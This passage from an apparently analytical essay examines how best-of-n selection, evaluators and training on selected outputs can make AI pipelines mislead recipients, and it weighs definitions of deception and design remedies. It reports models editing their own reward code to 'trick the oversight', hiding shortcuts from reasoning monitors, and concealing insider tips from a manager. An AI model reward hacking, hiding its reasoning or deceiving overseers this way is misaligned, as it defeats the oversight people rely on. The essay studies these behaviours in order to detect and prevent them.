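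Many real systems fall between these extremes. A coding agent that reads its own rejected attempts has some of the memory in Soares's story, and a planning call that can see the whole log has more. The case that the individual calls are innocent weakens as they share more information, because a call that can see what the evaluator has rejected, and why, can plan around the evaluator.

### When selected outputs become training data

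Developers often train models on outputs that an evaluator has selected. In one common method, *expert iteration*, a model attempts many tasks, a filter keeps the attempts that score above a threshold, and the developers train the model to produce more like them. The model itself then acquires the tendency that previously came from the selection step.

The gains also accumulate from one round of training to the next. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's reports hide an error and the evaluator always ranks those reports highest. Best-of-4 selection raises the share to about 4 per cent. If training on the winners teaches the model to imitate them exactly, a single call now hides an error 4 per cent of the time. After a second round the share is 15 per cent, after a third 47 per cent, and after a fourth 92 per cent. Four rounds of best-of-4 have the same effect as one best-of-256, except that the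 trained model hides errors at this rate without a selector.

But repeated training can't amplify an output that never appears. With a million prompts and 1,000 candidates for each, a deception that occurs once in a trillion outputs has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at all. A model could reach such behaviour only by learning milder forms first and generalising from them.

McKee-Reid and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation with expert iteration on GPT-4o mini. The tasks began with flattering a user's philosophical views and progressed to falsifying checklists. The last task, which they used only for testing, let the model edit the code that calculated its reward. After training on examples from attempts with feedback, the model had a single attempt and no feedback in each test. It still edited its reward in two of three runs of the experiment, though very rarely. In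 one case the model wrote in its reasoning that the change "will trick the oversight into giving me a higher score".

When the examples came from single attempts, the model never edited its reward. But two of those three runs stopped early because they produced too few examples for the next stage, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of feedback in particular. The tasks also rewarded only dishonest behaviour, which would make up at most a small share of ordinary training data. Some of the selected attempts were already deliberate lies, so the experiment doesn't show that training on purely innocent outputs can create an intention to deceive.

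A model trained on selected checkout reports might only acquire the habit of writing definite conclusions, with no intention of misleading the manager. Even so, the source of the problem would now lie in the model, and replacing the evaluator with a random draw would no longer remove it. After such training, we can't assume that the calls are innocent, and each one needs testing for the behaviour that the selector used to favour.

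### A penalty on written reasoning

Penalties during training can also teach a model to conceal what it is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for improper shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well.

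Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common, even though the use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, which on its own would have looked like progress. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

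The penalty applied when the model openly discussed a shortcut, and one way to avoid it was to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Nobody at Google wanted the model to hide anything, and the figures don't show whether the model was in any sense trying to conceal what it did.

This change came from training pressure, not selection by a pipeline, but selection could produce one as large. If 11.2 per cent of candidates are silent, an evaluator that always picks a silent candidate when there is one can raise the share to 38 per cent with best-of-4. Silence is a simple form of concealment that models already produce fairly often, so it takes little training or selection to make it much more common.

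## Is it deception, and whose?

The figures from Google's training run could not show whether the model was trying to conceal its shortcuts. How much that matters depends on the definition of deception. Most philosophers require an intention to deceive. Biologists usually don't, and a definition common in AI research requires only a systematic pattern of false beliefs.

### Definitions that require an intention

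Many philosophers hold that a deceiver must intend to cause a false belief. The dictionary definition of deceiving requires only causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* objects that this is too broad, because a white object would then deceive anyone who saw it in red light, and a speaker who announced a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, would deceive anyone who thought of C. S. Lewis. Philosophers who require intention for deception use "mislead" to cover both intentional and unintentional cases.

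On the traditional definition, the deceiver must also know or believe that the belief is false. Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver not believe it is true. For example, Michael might have no idea whether a bridge is safe but convince Gertrude that it is. If the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her on Carson's definition.

None of these definitions requires a false statement. Someone can deceive by using a true statement to imply a falsehood, which philosophers call *paltering*, or by staying silent. The checkout report's accuracy therefore doesn't rule out deception. The last call is innocent because nothing that went into producing it was aimed at creating a false belief.

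A minority of philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, accept that deception can be unintentional. Their definition would cover the checkout report, but also every honest mistake that a listener believes.

### Definitions from signalling theory

Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes of another species, then eat the males that respond. Fireflies presumably have no intentions, so biologists define deception by who gains and who loses. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave this idea a formal version in 2010. He measured the information that a signal m carries about a state of the world q as

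I(m, q) = log₂(P(q|m) / P(q))

where P(q) is the probability of q without the signal and P(q|m) is its probability given the signal. A signal carries misinformation if it makes a false state more probable or the true state less probable. As Artiga and Paternotte (2017) explain in *Deception*, Skyrms counts a misinforming signal as deceptive if senders systematically gain from it and receivers systematically lose.

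For the checkout page, the formula oddly assigns less misinformation to a false alarm from the pipeline than to one from a single analysis. In the earlier example, where 20 redesigns in 100 change sales, a false alarm from a single analysis raises the probability of a real change from 20 to 80 per cent, which is 2 bits of misinformation. A false alarm from a pipeline that runs twenty independent analyses raises it only to 28 per cent, which is about half a bit.

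By this measure, the pipeline misinforms less than an honest analyst. The formula uses the report's real worth, 28 per cent, but the manager doesn't know about the other analyses and takes it to be worth 80 per cent. The formula leaves out that gap, which is the damage done by selection.

Artiga and Paternotte reject the requirement that the deceiver gain and the deceived lose, since people tell white lies that help the listener and sometimes hurt the liar. On their account, something is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it succeeds. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection kept them. A speaker's intention can explain why a statement exists. A monkey that gives an alarm call by mistake misinforms the others without deceiving them, because alarm calls exist due to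 the many times they were right.

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, added that deception works by partly copying something else, as a stick insect copies a branch. They also decided that deception must have the function of causing or maintaining a false representation, so merely hiding the truth is not enough. The preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) credits their 2017 arguments and work by Don Fallis with persuading its author, a former opponent, to accept the functional approach.

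The checkout report looks exactly like a report of one analysis planned in advance, which it is not. It is less clear whether the report has the function of misinforming.

### A definition based on behaviour

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals, but it excludes false beliefs that arise by coincidence.

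Their wording doesn't settle whether the false beliefs must be a means to the other outcome or may be a side effect. Some passages say they must be a means. But their examples include language models that repeat popular misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because they learned to imitate human text. A reader's false belief doesn't help a model imitate text, so this example counts as deception only if side effects are allowed.

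A later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), also defines deception by its effects. But it requires that the false beliefs change recipients' behaviour in ways that benefit the signaller, which brings its definition closer to Skyrms's. The survey acknowledges that its basic definition suits a single bluff better than deception that adapts over time.

### Four selectors

The table applies these definitions to four ways a pipeline might deliver misleading results. It uses the looser reading of Park and colleagues' definition.

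| Who or what selects | Traditional definition | Skyrms | Artiga and Paternotte | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw | No | No | No | No |
| An evaluator that rewards clarity | No | No | No | Yes, if clear outputs mislead more often |
| An evaluator that rewards the recipient's approval | No | Yes, if recipients lose by it | Possibly | Yes, if pleasing outputs mislead more often |
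| A designer who knows of the bias and keeps it | Depends on the designer's aim | Yes, if the designer gains and recipients lose | Yes, if the false beliefs are the reason for keeping it | Yes |

A random draw can deliver a misleading result, and often will if most of the candidates are misleading, but the cause then lies in the calls that produced the candidates.

An evaluator that rewards clarity would choose the same report even if nobody were going to read it. Any false belief the report gives a reader is therefore a by-product of the selection, just as the heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood.

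The functional account gives no clear answer on whether this is deception. A manager who championed the new page may approve a report of good news because it is convincing, so the manager's belief helps explain why the report wins. But the manager would favour good news just as much if it were true. The report's function is to produce a pleasing belief, which may be true, whereas a stick insect's disguise works only by producing a false one.

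Whether the designer deceives anyone depends on whether she intends a false belief or only foresees it. Suppose she learns that dropping inconclusive analyses misleads managers, but keeps the filter because short reports are easier to read. If she regrets the false beliefs, she doesn't deceive anyone on the traditional definition. If she keeps the filter because managers who see clear results renew their subscriptions, she is using the false beliefs to make sales, and she meets all four definitions. A designer who leaves the attempt count out of the report so that managers won't ask questions deceives by omission.

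### When the model preferred the truth

To apply a definition of deception that requires intention, we have to know what produced the output. Shkolnikov gives the example of a program that tosses two coins. The first toss determines whether the program announces that it will trade on inside information, and the second determines whether it announces that it will admit to the trade. A quarter of the time, the program announces that it will trade and won't admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, even though the two tosses are unconnected.

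Shkolnikov describes four mistakes that researchers can make when they infer deceit from behaviour:

- *Deferred commitment* means treating a model's later report of a choice as proof that it had made the choice earlier.
- *Selection misattribution* means treating an output as the model's preference when something else selected it.
- *Utility misattribution* means treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the advantage of misleading someone contributed to it.
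- *Emergence misattribution* means treating a deceptive strategy as the model's own invention when the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

Shkolnikov tested each of these on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Their public weights made it possible to measure how likely each model was to give each answer before any selection.

To test selection, each model read a log of twenty events and answered questions such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. The models usually favoured the true answer. Shkolnikov then let an external random selector choose between "yes" and "no", and it returned the false answer about 53 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the transcripts would have thought the models were wrong more often than right.

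A coin toss between a true and a false answer should pick the false one about half the time, so the 53 per cent isn't evidence about either model. The experiment demonstrates the logical point that a false output doesn't reveal what the model preferred. It doesn't show that real pipelines mislead, because a random selector is no more likely to pick a misleading answer than a true one.

False answers also appeared without an external selector, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. The sampling settings left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false.

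In the test of deferred commitment, Shkolnikov asked the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Nothing in their state recorded a choice, and their later answers ranged over all ten. Once a sampled choice was in the conversation, the models gave explanations that fit it. So if a manager investigating the checkout pipeline asks the model in the last call why the report covers returning customers on mobile phones, the model may give a plausible reason even though a filter and a ranker made the choice.

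### When the recipient already knows

A separate experiment tested whether a model's preference for concealment depends on what the recipient knows. Shkolnikov rebuilt the insider-trading scene in which Scheurer and colleagues had tested GPT-4. A trading system called Alpha has acted on a secret tip, and a manager called Amy asks whether it received inside information. In one version of the prompt, Amy knows only what Alpha reported about the trade's origin, while in the other she has already received the message containing the tip.

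With no money depending on the answer, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy was uninformed, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. These are averages, and the difference varied greatly with the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the prompt for the informed Amy also states the correct answer to her question, that Alpha heard of the merger before it was public. That reminder could make a truthful answer more likely regardless of what the model represents about Amy's beliefs. Shkolnikov used more closely matched descriptions in a follow-up experiment, but the first run failed its checks and the second was inconclusive. It therefore remains uncertain what causes the prompts' real effect.

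Other tests explored whose aim the concealment served. An instruction to maximise returns raised concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment protected the gains. It still raised concealment by 3 and 4 points when concealment would lose them, so the models were not simply pursuing the stated goal. This result is exploratory because checks on whether the models had represented the payoffs correctly fell short.

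In the final experiment, some prompts gave Alpha an objective and a reason to conceal the tip, while others also spelled out the tactic. Adding the tactic raised concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Much of the behaviour therefore came from the prompt, although Shkolnikov had not preregistered this experiment. None of the tests identified a deceptive objective of the model's own.

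### A recipient-change test for pipelines

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest a similar test for animals. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden. It may only have learned that whining opens the door, or it may whine because of what its owner will believe. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit, which Smith and colleagues call *conditioned* deception. In *tactical* deception, an agent acts to affect what someone else believes, as a poker player does when bluffing. A stick insect's deception is *passive*, because it looks like a stick whoever is watching.

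The same idea gives a test for a pipeline's selector:

1. Run the calls once and store every candidate.
2. Give these candidates to the evaluator many times, changing only the description of what the recipient knows or would approve of.
3. Compare the outputs that it selects.
4. If they differ, check whether the recipient would be left with a false belief.

The last step is necessary because a specialist and a beginner may need different explanations of the same facts. The descriptions should be similar in length and should not restate the facts at issue, or they could introduce the same weakness as the prompt about Amy. The test is cleaner than Shkolnikov's in one respect, because the candidates already exist and information about the recipient cannot affect their content, so any change must come from the evaluator.

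In the original checkout pipeline, the filter and ranker select the same report whether the manager has read all twenty analyses or none, and whether the manager proposed the redesign or opposed it. The manager still ends up with a false belief. A negative result therefore shows only that a pipeline's selection doesn't depend on the audience described to it, not that the pipeline is harmless.

Suppose one of the two surviving analyses shows a rise in sales among returning customers and the other shows a fall among new ones. A judge model chooses the report that "the manager will find most useful". It picks the report of the rise in 90 of 100 trials when the manager is described as having proposed the redesign, and in 20 of 100 when the manager is described as having opposed it. The data and the candidates are the same in both cases, so the judge is responding to what the manager would like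 to hear.

A third candidate, which states that eighteen of the twenty analyses found nothing conclusive, makes it possible to test the effect of what the manager knows. The count is most useful to a manager who hasn't seen the log. If the judge selects this candidate mainly for managers who *have* seen the log, and gives the others a single striking result, usefulness can't easily explain the pattern, because the judge would be leaving out the count for the managers this could mislead.

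The judge is itself a model call, so such a result would cast doubt on that call's innocence. The pipeline might then contain an ordinary deceptive model as its evaluator.

The test can also miss a preference for pleasing reports. A reward model trained on many people's approval may favour such reports without any information about the current reader. Like the stick insect, it would behave the same way in front of every audience. To detect this preference, researchers would have to vary the evaluator's training, for example by training two copies on ratings from people with opposite wishes and comparing what they select.

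### The case for blaming the whole

If no call in the checkout pipeline deceives the manager, but the pipeline reliably produces the false belief, the deceiver may be the pipeline as a whole. People already speak of companies this way. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the practice in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that an organised group is an agent if it has representations of the world, motivations, and the capacity to act on them.

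A group's conclusions can differ from those of all its members. Suppose three judge calls each check a report's data, method and interpretation, and the report is sound only if all three parts are. One call finds a fault in the data, another in the method, and the third in the interpretation, so each concludes that the report is unsound. But a pipeline that takes a majority vote on each part finds every part sound by two votes to one, and it accepts the report. That verdict comes from how the pipeline combines the votes, not from any individual call.

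An unexpected verdict is not in itself a lie. Jennifer Lackey holds that a group lies if it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive in stating it. In *Group Belief*, she sees a danger in the widespread view that a group can believe something none of its members believes. If a tobacco company believed whatever its board officially adopted, the board could adopt the belief that smoking is safe. The company could then say so without lying, even if every director knew it was false. Lackey instead ties a group's belief to what enough of its decision-making members believe.

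Lackey's objection carries over to pipelines. If we treated the checkout pipeline's final report as what it "believes", the report could never conflict with its beliefs. The stored candidates are a better guide to what it believes, and eighteen of the twenty were inconclusive. The report gives a different impression, but it states nothing false and no call intends to deceive, so the pipeline doesn't lie in Lackey's sense.

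List and Pettit also set a higher standard for responsibility than for agency. A responsible agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options morally, and control which one it takes. The checkout pipeline cannot consider whether it ought to mention the other nineteen analyses. List (2021) tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, could qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions, but a filter and a ranker are far from meeting those conditions.

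### Beliefs, bias and the designer

A critic could object that a pipeline has no beliefs. Park and colleagues reply that, on many philosophical theories, we are entitled to attribute beliefs and goals to AI systems if they help to explain complex behaviour. That is a reasonable defence for a model that plans a betrayal in a strategy game. But the simple rules of the filter and the ranker fully explain the checkout pipeline's choice, so attributing a belief to it adds nothing. The objection is therefore a good reason not to call the pipeline a liar, but it doesn't affect definitions of deception based on effects.

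Another objection is that "bias" is a better word than "deception". Bias is a difference between the selected outputs and the pool they came from, and it need not mislead anyone, because a reader who knows the number of attempts can correct for it. The word therefore covers the cause but not the false belief. For the original checkout pipeline, "selection bias that misleads the manager" covers both without suggesting a motive. That phrase fits less well for the judge that gives each manager their preferred answer, because that judge's choice depends on the reader.

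The most serious objection is that blaming the system lets its designer escape blame. A software company could tell the manager that "the AI" was deceptive, without mentioning that someone wrote the filter. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that holding organisations responsible, in addition to their members, can close some "responsibility gaps", cases where a group causes harm but the individuals' responsibility falls short of it. In the checkout case, the company that built the pipeline is a suitable organisation to hold responsible, whether or not the pipeline is an agent.

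List also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or someone has agreed to take on the liability. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding given the technical difficulties, and that an AI system's quality can be checked in other ways.

The designer's blame depends on what they knew and could have found out. A designer in the 1990s might not have foreseen the effect of preferring definite answers. A designer who can replace the filter with a random draw and compare the results has less excuse, and one who has seen the comparison and changed nothing has none. The manager's company may share the blame if it chose the settings or ignored a disclosed number of attempts.

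### What the label changes

Retraining or replacing the model would achieve nothing in the checkout pipeline, because even a perfectly honest model would feed its outputs to the same filter. Calling the *model* deceptive therefore suggests the wrong remedy. Shkolnikov makes a similar point about the software around a model, which can set the model's objective, return results to it and force it to try again. If the behaviour stops when this software is removed, the objective came from outside the model.

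For pipelines, the observations point to different places:

| Observation | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The misleading pattern disappears with a random draw | The evaluator and the people who chose it |
| The pattern remains with a random draw | The model, its training or its prompts |
| The selected output changes with the recipient's wishes or knowledge | The evaluator's instructions and training |
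| The designer knew of the pattern and kept it | The designer's reasons, and what recipients were told |

More than one row can apply, as when a model trained on selected outputs has acquired the evaluator's preference.

The label also affects how much to trust a reassuring test result. Smith and colleagues set aside flattery and similar behaviour because developers can measure it and correct it with ordinary training. A model that deceives strategically might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. A fixed filter can't do that, so its results on realistic test cases are good evidence of how it will behave in use. Calling both "deception" without qualification could lead a company to look for hidden motives in a filter, or to trust a scheming model because it passed a test suited to filters.

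The distinction matters less to the person who has been misled. The forum post *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* reserves "deception" for knowingly giving people false or misleading information, and its author is unsure whether the flattery of current models qualifies. One commenter replied with the example of a system that reports on its own activity. Human raters prefer polite reports, so training makes the reports more and more polite, until raters can hardly find any sign of trouble in them. The raters would then approve the system for use, even if it had not planned this.

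## Which pipeline designs make it more or less likely?

A pipeline's designers decide how many candidates it draws, what its evaluator sees, how it chooses among the candidates and what it tells the recipient. Each of these choices can make misleading results rarer, but usually the pipeline then costs more to run or withholds some good answers. Most experiments on these choices count wrong answers and do not measure what recipients come to believe.

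### What the evaluator sees and rewards

An evaluator can't base its choice on information it doesn't have. The AI Scientist v2 often chose the experiment with the worst training record when that experiment had the best test score. If its selector had received only the training and validation scores, reversing the test scores could not have changed its choices. Withholding the test scores would have almost no downside, because the system can still run the final test after it has chosen.

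The checkout pipeline's ranker could similarly choose among the twenty analyses using only descriptions of their methods, with the results removed. If the page had no effect, the chosen analysis would give a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time. However, this only removes the selection between calls. A call that tries several customer groups and writes up the most striking one has already chosen its method based on the data, so each call would also have to fix its method before opening the data.

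An evaluator that isn't given a description of the recipient can't tailor its choice to what that person wants to hear, but specialists and beginners then get the same report. If the evaluator needs the description, the recipient-change test can show whether the description affects its choice.

Hiding the log of earlier work from a model that checks it doesn't always help. Xu's video judge did much better without the log, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found mixed results for coding agents. They gave a separate model, the critic, either the agent's code changes alone or the changes plus a full record of its work. When the critic worked from the task's requirements, adding the record raised the average gain in accuracy from 6.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark and lowered it from 6.6 to 3.9 on another. Their critic could run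 its own tests, whereas Xu's judge could only look at frames and read. It is probably safer to use a log to find things to check than to treat it as evidence that the work succeeded.

A check must also test what its designer thinks it tests. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested its own catalogue of automatic checks by deliberately damaging the work they were meant to inspect. It found 47 checks that a missing item could satisfy, so an agent might pass by deleting the file. One check meant to catch invented legal citations searched only for citation formats already in its reference list, so it missed an invented case in an unfamiliar format.

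After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged items, but they accepted 23.3 per cent of items with a new family of defects. A false acceptance rate is therefore reliable only if it is measured on defects that nobody used to improve the checks.

### A second evaluator

In the earlier example with 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, 42 per cent of delivered answers were wrong when the pipeline allowed fifty attempts. Suppose the programmer adds a second check that, like the first, passes 90 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and the pipeline delivers only answers that pass both.

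| Design | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Wrong share of delivered answers | Candidates drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, up to 50 attempts | 566 | 409 | 25 | 42% | 8,800 |
| Two checks with the same errors, up to 50 | 566 | 409 | 25 | 42% | 8,800 |
| Two checks with partly shared errors, up to 50 | 609 | 278 | 113 | 31% | 14,000 |
| Two independent checks, up to 50 | 658 | 49 | 294 | 7% | 20,300 |
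| One check, up to 3 | 496 | 77 | 427 | 13% | 2,100 |
| Two independent checks, up to 3 | 490 | 4 | 506 | 0.8% | 2,200 |

An independent second check cuts the share of wrong answers to 7 per cent. It also produces more right answers, because when it rejects a wrong answer that the first check accepted, the pipeline keeps trying and sometimes finds a right one. The pipeline has to generate more than twice as many candidates, and it also has to run the extra check. If the two checks make the same errors, adding the second doesn't change the results.

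Real model judges fall in between. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. The shared mistakes also leaned in one direction, since in about half of them the judges saw a contradiction where there was none.

If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ between pairs, their votes carry as much information as this number of independent votes:

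k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By this formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. The third row of the table applies a correlation of 0.39 to the two checks, for both right and wrong answers. The wrong share then falls only to 31 per cent.

Using different models helps only to a limited extent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. A different kind of check, such as a calculation or a database query, is more likely to fail on different answers from the ones the models get wrong. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that one more vote matters only when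 the existing vote is close, and it cites a system that calls a logic solver when five models split three to two. That saves money, but the solver wouldn't be called on the 51 items where all nine judges agreed on the wrong answer.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring a candidate to pass a model judge as well as a fixed rule can't increase false acceptances. This is true for a single candidate, but a retrying pipeline draws a new one after every rejection, so a second check can lead to more wrong answers. In the example, the number of wrong answers rises slightly, from 409 to 415, if the second check accepts every wrong answer the first one accepts and independently rejects a tenth of the right answers.

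A separate critic seems better value than asking an agent to check itself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared 17 ways of organising checks across seven coding models. On the Terminal-Bench benchmark, reviews by a critic raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the usual cost. Making the agent recheck its work before finishing raised accuracy by 0.7 to 6.0 points, and the versions that rejected its first attempt to finish cost at least 1.6 times the usual amount. On the second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the best form of self-checking raised accuracy almost as much as the best critic (6.2 points against 6.6) but again cost more. These figures measure how often the final work was right after any revisions, not how often a critic approved wrong work.

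### The number of attempts

In the example, lowering the limit from fifty attempts to three cuts the share of wrong answers from 42 to 13 per cent. The pipeline returns 70 fewer right answers and 332 fewer wrong ones, and it generates less than a quarter as many candidates. A limit works because later attempts go mostly to hard tasks.

A step may make more attempts than the programmer's limit allows, because in many pipelines a failure at a late step can send the work back to an earlier one, which then gets a fresh allowance. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that if a pipeline permits R such repairs in total, the maximum number of attempts is (R + 1) times the sum of the limits for the individual steps. With two repairs, a step limited to three attempts could make nine. If every task in the example used up to nine attempts as needed, the wrong share would be 26 per cent. The repair limit must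 cover the whole pipeline, because with separate limits two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever.

More candidates also give a strict filter more chances to fail. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots that choose among several possible movements. A verifier predicts each movement's short-term effects and scores it for safety and progress. The researchers built errors into these predictions, then allowed only movements that the verifier predicted to be safe. At the same saved decision points, the number of unsafe movements chosen rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. Some of this rise may be because, with only five candidates, the verifier more often predicted that none was safe and so chose nothing.

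More candidates still helped on average. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of verifier error, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent. With a perfect verifier, it rose to 49.8 per cent. The serious declines were in particular tasks, such as handing over a can of soda, where safe completion fell from 50 per cent with five candidates to 10 per cent with 75.

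### Quantilizers

A pipeline can draw many candidates without always taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a rule, the *quantilizer*, in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected value and picks one at random from the top share, such as the top 10 per cent (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

Suppose a pipeline draws 100 reports and delivers a random one of the ten with the highest scores. If one report in 1,000 hides an error, the 100 candidates contain 0.1 such reports on average. Each has at most a one in ten chance of delivery, so the pipeline delivers one at most 1 per cent of the time. Best-of-100 could deliver one almost 10 per cent of the time. In general, if a quantilizer picks from the top share q, then

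chance of delivering an output ≤ chance that a single call produces it / q

The same limit applies to expected harm. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent does at most ten times as much harm on average as a random draw, and one that picks from the top 1 per cent does at most a hundred times as much. This holds for any kind of harm, however badly the evaluator misjudges it.

Best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit as a quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth of outputs, but the quantilizer's picks score higher on average. The winner of best-of-10 is at the 91st percentile of scores on average, while the quantilizer's pick is at about the 95th. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit does better on the evaluator's own measure.

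The earlier bell-curve examples roughly illustrate the benefit and drawback of *softer* selection, such as picking at random from the ten highest-scoring candidates instead of taking the top one. When misleading candidates had more variable scores than sound ones, the highest-scoring of 100 was misleading 35 per cent of the time. A random pick from the top ten would be misleading about 12 per cent of the time, close to the 10 per cent in the whole pool. But when score errors were harmless and as variable as quality, the highest-scoring of 100 had a quality of 1.8, while a random pick from the top ten would average only 1.2, losing about a third of the improvement.

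A limit of ten times the usual rate offers no protection against something that one call in ten already does. The limit also weakens when a pipeline selects repeatedly, because the limits multiply. A designer can avoid this by quantilizing complete reports instead of separate passages. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

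Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that whether quantilizing offers the best guarantee depends on the direction of the evaluator's errors. It does if there is a limit on how far the score can understate an action's value but not on how far it can overstate it. If only overstatement is limited, either imitating the demonstrations or maximising the score has a better guarantee.

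Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple video games with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot got points for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel forward without falling over. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three games, they beat systems that maximised the score. They clearly beat imitation of the demonstrations in only one game, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The abstract's claim that they outperform the baselines is therefore too strong.

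*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limited optimisation as a safety measure for advanced AI agents because it restricts good plans along with bad ones, which reduces performance too much. The objection is weaker for a pipeline that only drafts reports, where the hundredth candidate may add little. In the checkout example, a random pick from the ten clearest analyses would deliver one of the two false alarms a fifth of the time, whereas the original filter always delivered one.

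### Tuned and pessimistic selection

Quantilizers need no information about where the evaluator goes wrong. Other methods use such information to give up less quality. Khalaf and colleagues studied soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with a probability that rises with its score:

probability of choosing a candidate ∝ exp(λ × score)

When λ is zero, every candidate has an equal chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. They also introduced *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws the number of candidates at random (one plus a number from a Poisson distribution with average μ) and picks the highest-scoring one. It is simple, with only μ to adjust, and comes very close to the best possible trade-off between raising the score and staying near the model's usual outputs. It doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself, because true quality still falls if μ is too high.

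The third method, *HedgeTune*, uses a sample of outputs that have both the evaluator's scores and more trustworthy ones, which a developer collects. It looks for the setting at which slightly stronger selection would no longer improve the trustworthy score. For soft best-of-n with a fixed number of candidates, this is the setting at which higher evaluator scores no longer go with higher quality among the outputs the pipeline tends to choose.

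In one test, the researchers made an evaluator wrong about only the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more candidates, well-tuned soft selection gave an average true score roughly 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test with small reward models trained on noisy preferences, tuning avoided the later decline in quality. When an evaluator consistently gave worse responses higher scores, the best setting was no selection.

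HedgeTune inherits the flaws of whatever supplies the trustworthy scores. Khalaf and colleagues used a larger reward model for this in the realistic test, and they suggest a model judge as another option. If that judge also rewards unjustified certainty, HedgeTune will find the setting the judge scores highest. The method also relies on quality having a single peak, which Gui and colleagues showed isn't guaranteed.

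Yu and colleagues tried *pessimistic* best-of-n, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so the pipeline subtracts a multiple of the network's error from each answer's score. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
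|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On school mathematics (GSM8K), the penalty removed most of the decline seen with ordinary best-of-n. On the other two sets, where the reward model was unreliable, ignoring it and choosing the most familiar answer worked even better. The penalty may have helped partly by favouring answers in the expected format. In one of the paper's examples, a long, wrong answer without the required ending ranked first of 1,000 by the reward model's score and 996th after the penalty.

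A preference for familiar answers could do little to screen out many misleading ones, such as popular misconceptions or reports of a significant rise in sales, because these are familiar too. A report that eighteen of twenty analyses found nothing might be penalized for being unusual. Yu and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct.

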